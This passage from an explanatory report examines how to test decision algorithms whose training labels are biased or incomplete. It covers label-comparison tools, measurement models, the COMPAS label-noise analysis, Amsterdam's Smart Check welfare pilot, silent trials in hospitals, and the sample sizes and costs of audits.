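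Watson-Daniels and colleagues also searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients, and found that these put 95% on conditions and 5% on total costs. The search aimed to raise one group's share of the patients selected rather than to treat equal need equally. A hospital would need other evidence, such as blood tests, to believe that those weights matched need more closely.

The method requires records of every candidate target for the same people. It also assumes that each target is reasonable, so it would miss any flaw they all share. For example, a man who never sees a doctor has low costs and no diagnosed conditions, so he stays off the list under every combination, and his exclusion would count as a stable decision however ill he was.

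### Comparing how easy each group is to learn

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes AEquity, a tool that compares candidate labels using a small sample. It trains a neural network to compress patients' records and rebuild them. The errors shrink as the network sees more records, and AEquity uses the shape of this learning curve to estimate how many records the network needs to learn a group's patterns. The reasoning is that if a label means the same thing for Black and White patients, the patients it marks as high-risk in each group should be similar, and the network should need about the same number of records for each group.

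Gulamali and colleagues tried this on 1,024 patients from the hospital data, about 3% of those available. When total costs defined high risk, the gap between Black and White patients was 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). The scale is logarithmic, so the network needed about 1.4 times as many records for one group as for the other. Avoidable costs also produced a significant gap. When chronic conditions were the label, the gap was not significantly different from zero (−0.04 to 0.16).

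The tool therefore favoured the same target as the original audit, although nobody had specified health as the hospital's goal. This does not clearly contradict the playbook's warning about automatic checks, since somebody had already put chronic conditions on the list of candidates, and the researchers chose this example because earlier work had shown which labels were biased.

The size of the gap between groups also doesn't establish whether a label is valid. Even a perfect label could produce a gap if high-risk patients mostly had diabetes in one group and cancer in the other, while a label that missed the same kinds of illness in both groups could produce none. Among low-risk patients in the hospital data, all three labels produced gaps, with the smallest for chronic conditions.

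The target that the tool ranks best may also not suit the purpose of the decision. Using a national health survey, Gulamali and colleagues compared forecasts of death over different periods. The gap between Black and White participants was 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five, so they chose five years. A hospice trying to identify people likely to die in the next few months would still need the shorter forecast, even if the network learns it much less evenly across groups.

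Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that AEquity can't identify the cause of a gap unless the data include that cause. If every available label is distorted, a team still has to pay experts to produce a better one.

### Combining several imperfect measures

A team may have many measures of need without trusting any of them completely. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, treat health as a hidden variable and estimate it from what several recorded measures have in common. In simplified form, each measure follows the formula

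measure = baseline + strength × health + shift × group + error

A measure's strength is how closely it follows health, and its shift is how much it differs between groups when health is the same. The researchers used eight measures from the artificial hospital data: total costs, avoidable costs, the number of chronic conditions, and tests of blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol, kidney function and anaemia.

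Even after a forecast of costs was adjusted for race, Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. Forecasting the hidden variable instead almost removed that difference. In the model, care for White patients cost an estimated 21.9% more than care for equally healthy Black patients (95% confidence interval 18.7% to 25.2%). The paper's text and a table give opposite directions for this gap, but only the direction in the text fits the original audit.

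The main assumption is that the measures vary independently among people with the same health. This is doubtful here. Avoidable costs are part of total costs, so an error in one is likely to appear in the other. All eight measures also depend on whether a patient sees a doctor, so they may all reflect access to care as well as health. The hidden variable would then partly measure access, and the new forecast would still underrate people who rarely see a doctor.

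The estimates of the shifts have a similar problem. Boeschoten and colleagues estimated the shift in costs and then repeated the procedure for the other seven measures. Each estimate assumes that the remaining measures are comparable between groups, yet all eight shifts, including the one for chronic conditions, differed significantly from zero. The researchers needed at least one measure they knew to be fair, but they could not identify one from the data.

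A team that builds such a model must also decide whether each group should have its own version. For selection tests, psychologists often recommend separate versions, which give every group the same average score. If one group really is sicker, equal averages hide the difference, and a programme that ranked people by score would miss some of those who most need help.

*Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness* compared a version shared across groups with separate versions for each group, using simulations with 1,000 people. The shared version produced smaller errors within groups and better calibrated scores, and a test on health data also favoured it. However, the simulated groups differed in health by design, which gave the shared version an advantage. Kraus and Kern say the choice depends heavily on the context, and separate versions may not be practical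 for small groups.

### When no better measure exists

When a team cannot measure the outcome directly, as with crime, it can calculate how wrong the label would have to be to overturn its conclusions. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, do this for COMPAS, where the label is re-arrest and the outcome of interest is reoffending.

In the Broward County data, COMPAS gave low scores to 48% of the White defendants who were re-arrested and high scores to 23% of those who were not. If 400 of 1,000 White defendants were re-arrested, 192 of them would have had low scores, and 138 of the other 600 would have had high scores. If 120 of those 600 had reoffended without being caught, the true error rates would depend on which scores those 120 people had.

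| | Judged by arrests | All 120 had low scores | All 120 had high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders with low scores | 48% | 60% | 37% |
| Non-reoffenders with high scores | 23% | 29% | 4% |

If 12% of White defendants in the Florida data reoffended without being arrested, and all reoffending by Black defendants led to arrest, the true reoffending rates of the two groups would be equal. Fogliato and colleagues found that even then, the gaps in error rates between the groups would be wider than they appear in the arrest data, for most ways of dividing the hidden reoffenders between high and low scores.

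This analysis needs only the scores, the labels and a range of plausible error rates, but the range must come from other evidence. Surveys suggest that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests. A team might therefore allow for more hidden offending in drug cases than in violent ones. Too narrow a range could falsely reassure the team.

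Fogliato and colleagues also assume in their main analysis that nobody is arrested for a crime they didn't commit, and that the police catch every Black defendant who reoffends. They admit that neither assumption is realistic, and they show how to drop the second.

Selective labels need a different method because some outcomes are missing rather than wrong. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, consider every value the missing outcomes could have. Their method can sometimes show that an existing algorithm could be improved, whatever those values are. It then constructs an alternative that makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap in how often each group is selected.

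That result is based on statistical parity, a measure of fairness that ignores differences in need. If the team assumes that cases with and without a recorded outcome are alike after accounting for everything on file, it can use other measures of fairness and get more precise answers. The tips in the benefits agency example would break that assumption if nobody had recorded them. The October 2026 draft does not yet apply the method to real data.

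## Trial runs before launch: silent trials and pilots

Statistical tests use records of past cases, but an organisation can also try an algorithm on new ones. In a *silent trial*, the algorithm scores live cases, but the people deciding them don't see its output. In a *pilot*, staff use the output for a limited time. Amsterdam did something close to both with Smart Check, an algorithm for screening welfare applications. It is probably the best-documented pilot of its kind, because the city disclosed the model and ran journalists' tests on data it could not share under privacy law.

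### What Smart Check predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's initial check. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it did investigate, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

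Anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes Amsterdam's main aim as keeping people out of debt, rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. The ideal target was therefore something like whether an application would lead to an overpayment, but the model learned from 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

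The model had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input:

log-odds of "investigation-worthy" = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

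Anyone can plot each f as a curve, so an official could see how much a third address raised someone's score. But the official could not tell from the curve whether people with three addresses were more likely to be overpaid or whether investigators had just been more suspicious of them.

### The first bias test

The city tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. A flag counted as wrong if the experts saw no need to investigate.

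Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much the result depended on the definition of fairness.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

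The city chose the measure in the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. The measure in the fourth row is closer to equity for a burden because it compares people whose conduct is the same, and it shows a difference of 70%. The third row understates the problem because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. The figures imply that 60% of non-Dutch applicants were labelled worth investigating, against 47% of Dutch applicants.

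Every row also depends on the label. If investigators were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some of the "correct" flags were mistakes and the true gap was wider.

The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they launch a model. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

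### Reweighting the past

The city tried to correct the difference by nationality but not the one by sex. It changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled that way. One standard method gives each case the weight

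weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) / share of cases with both

A Western case with the label then counts as 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.25 cases, and a non-Western case with the label as 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.83. The weights are reversed for cases without the label. After weighting, 50 in each group appear to be worth investigating.

This is sensible if the original difference came from prejudiced investigators. If it came from real differences in the applications, perhaps because newcomers struggle more with Dutch forms, the weights train the model on a false pattern. The city could not tell which explanation was right without a better measure of who had been overpaid.

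In further tests, the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The city also found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city never checked.

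### The objections

Amsterdam's data protection officer, an independent data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, and the city completed assessments of privacy and human rights. But in March 2022, after three meetings, the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates, called for the experiment to stop. It argued that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council also considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor and objected to the lack of democratic control.

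The city removed age and some other inputs, then went ahead. That dealt with one objection, but the council had also asked whether the check was justified at all, and making the model fairer or more accurate could not settle that.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting the model for nationality might leave it unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. In November 2023, he recommended ending the project.

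### What happened in the live pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023, although accounts differ on the exact months. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

| | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
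| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and that its flags were correct about as often as caseworkers' had been.

The excess of flags has a likely explanation. More than half of the training cases carried the "investigation-worthy" label, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. If half of the training cases deserved investigation and 7% of new applications did, the odds at that score would be

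(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

This is a chance of about 9%, not 56%. The calculation assumes that applications worth investigating look the same in both sets of data, and that the other applications do too. Lighthouse Reports also suspects that the threshold was too low and notes that the city could easily have raised it.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. In the pilot, the model and the caseworkers appeared biased in the same direction, and in both cases other staff had decided which flags were wrong. One possible explanation is that these investigators may have been more lenient towards Dutch applicants. Suppose 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants have made equally serious errors, and the model flags them all. If investigators let off 50 of the Dutch applicants and only 40 of the others, the model will seem biased against Dutch people, because more of its flags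 on them will count as wrong. This explanation fits poorly with the first test, in which experts' judgements produced the opposite pattern, but testing the model against the investigators' judgements could not rule it out.

### Was it better than the caseworkers?

The city's research platform says the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. But Lighthouse Reports found that the model flagged more applications and was right about as often, which would mean it produced more false positives. The journalists' version is better supported because they published their figures and code, while the city's summary gives no numbers. The journalists' data have problems too, since the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says city officials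 ran the journalists' code and returned only totals.

The pilot's design made the question difficult to settle. The Pulitzer Center article says that a person reviewed each application the model scored, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model replaced the old screening entirely, leaving nothing to compare it with. The accounts may differ partly because, according to the register, an enforcement officer checked each flagged application but knew that the model had flagged it. That is different from having a caseworker choose independently from the same applications. The city could have had the model and a caseworker each screen every application for a month, then sent those flagged by either to investigators who didn't know which had flagged them.

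In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whom its own test had found to be biased. It estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

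The pilot therefore showed that the model flagged too many applications and that its bias had changed direction, neither of which the earlier tests and written assessments had predicted. The city could have found the gap for parents without a pilot, by comparing parents with other applicants in the earlier data. None of the published accounts describes a test of the label against overpayments or later debt. At every stage, the city checked whether the model agreed with officials' judgement that an application deserved investigation.

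### Silent trials in hospitals

Amsterdam's first bias test resembled a silent trial because the model processed real applications without affecting anyone. The results led the city to change the model. Hospitals use a more formal version. They freeze the algorithm during the trial, connect it to live patient data, and store its predictions where doctors can't see them. Later they compare the predictions with what happened to the patients.

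Silent trials are becoming more common. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running them in pathology laboratories, cites a recent review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. According to *STEP*, a silent trial lets a hospital check how well a model performs, whether it runs reliably, whether the data it needs are available, and whether its predictions come in time to act on. That list does not include equity between groups or any outcome other than the one the model predicts. A hospital can break performance down by race or sex, but it will usually still compare predictions with the label.

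Silent trials are good at catching practical faults. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes a system used at Stanford to run models inside electronic medical records, gives the example of developers selecting a study population using facts nobody could have known at the time of the prediction. Suppose developers train a model to predict at admission which patients will have complications, but exclude patients who went home within a day. On a real ward, nobody knows at admission who will go home that soon, so the model has to score those patients too, and it may do badly.

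Nobody sees the algorithm's scores during a silent trial, so the scores cannot distort the outcomes used to judge them by changing patients' care. But those outcomes still reflect the care patients ordinarily get.

Singapore General Hospital tried a variant with a chatbot that answers questions about preparing patients for surgery. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes how five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions as usual before putting their questions to the chatbot. They then recorded whether its advice matched what they had decided with the senior doctor. This protects patients and measures how often the advice agrees with usual practice. If the senior doctors undertreated pain in some patients, a chatbot that did the same would score well.

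### What trial runs can miss

A silent trial cannot show how staff will react to a score. They may ignore it, follow it too readily, or use it only when it confirms what they already think. A pilot can show this, but staff may behave differently while they know managers are watching. A pilot of a few months is also too short to reveal slow harms. In Amsterdam, for example, an overpayment might not become a debt until a year or two later. People who heard that an algorithm was screening applications might stop applying, and they would not appear in the pilot's data. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that discrimination can really only be determined after it has occurred.

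Neither a silent trial nor a pilot will reveal that an algorithm has the wrong target unless somebody also collects a better measure of the outcome. If a hospital had run a silent trial of the cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited, it would have compared the forecasts with the next year's bills, and the algorithm would have passed. Adding blood test results to the comparison could have shown that cost was the wrong target.

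According to *DEPLOYR*, the ultimate test of a model is its causal effect on outcomes, and hospitals can measure that effect by using the DEPLOYR software to randomly vary where predictions are sent. The Colorado child protection trial measured an effect this way, with hospital injuries as the outcome, but it needed 16 months and more than 4,000 children.

### How many cases a pilot needs

Small pilots often can't tell a real gap between groups from chance. Suppose a city wants to compare the share of applicants wrongly flagged in two groups, p₁ and p₂. A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each group:

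n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the stated size. The table applies the formula to gaps of 5 percentage points.

| Rates in the two groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 |
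| 47.5% and 52.5% | 1,560 |

A pilot with two equal-sized groups therefore needs about 900 to 3,100 cases, and 1,400 is a reasonable figure if roughly one person in eight is wrongly flagged. A pilot needs many more if one group is small. If the group with the 15% rate makes up a tenth of applicants and everyone else has a rate of 10%, the total rises from about 1,400 to 4,300.

A city can use only the flagged applications to compare how often flags are wrong. If flags are wrong about half the time and the model flags 7% of applications, the city needs about 3,100 flags, which would take about 45,000 applications.

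Amsterdam's pilot, with 1,600 applications, was large enough to reliably detect the 22% relative difference in wrongful flags between the sexes only if such flags were common. If half the applications came from women and 30% of men were wrongly flagged, the gap would be 6.6 percentage points, which the pilot was just large enough to detect reliably. If only 10% of men were wrongly flagged, the gap would be 2.2 points, and the city would have needed about 3,200 people of each sex. A comparison of migrant women with everyone else would have been even less reliable.

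Testing many groups, on the other hand, raises the risk of false alarms. With eight independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. A city should therefore decide before the pilot which gaps matter most and how large a gap would make it stop.

### Paying for a better outcome

To test the label as well as the model, a city would have to thoroughly check a random sample of applications, including ones nobody suspects. In Amsterdam, reviewers who had not seen the score could have worked out what each applicant was entitled to, then checked a year later for overpayments and debts.

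Most of the cost would be staff time. If a full review takes four hours at €60 an hour, reviewing 1,400 applications would cost €336,000, a little under two thirds of what Amsterdam spent on the whole project. Reviewing a sample of 200 would cost €48,000. If reviewers disagreed with the label in a fifth of those cases, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to show that the label is poor but not to compare small groups. A hospital might instead use a blood test and a short questionnaire, which would probably cost far less per person.

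Random samples are an expensive way to study rare events. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, as the Participation Council said, a sample of 1,400 will contain about 42 fraudulent ones, too few to show whether the model misses more fraud in one group than in another. A cheaper design checks every flagged application and a random share of the rest. If the model flags 112 of 1,600 applications, the city could review all of those and a quarter of the other 1,488, counting each reviewed unflagged application four times. That takes 484 reviews and costs about €116,000. The results are less precise for unflagged applicants, because each one reviewed stands for four people.

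The review also burdens the applicants, most of whom will have done nothing wrong. Random selection at least spreads that burden evenly, and the city could keep paying benefits during the review.

Dutch municipalities already add random samples to the other methods they use to choose existing welfare recipients for re-examination, according to *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024). A city that does this would only need to record the results so that it can compare groups.

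Amsterdam has since planned its own random checks. In a 2024 letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink announced a pilot that would add them to the checks staff make in response to tips and other signals. The pilot would test whether bias plays a role in enforcement by city staff, and would not involve an algorithm.
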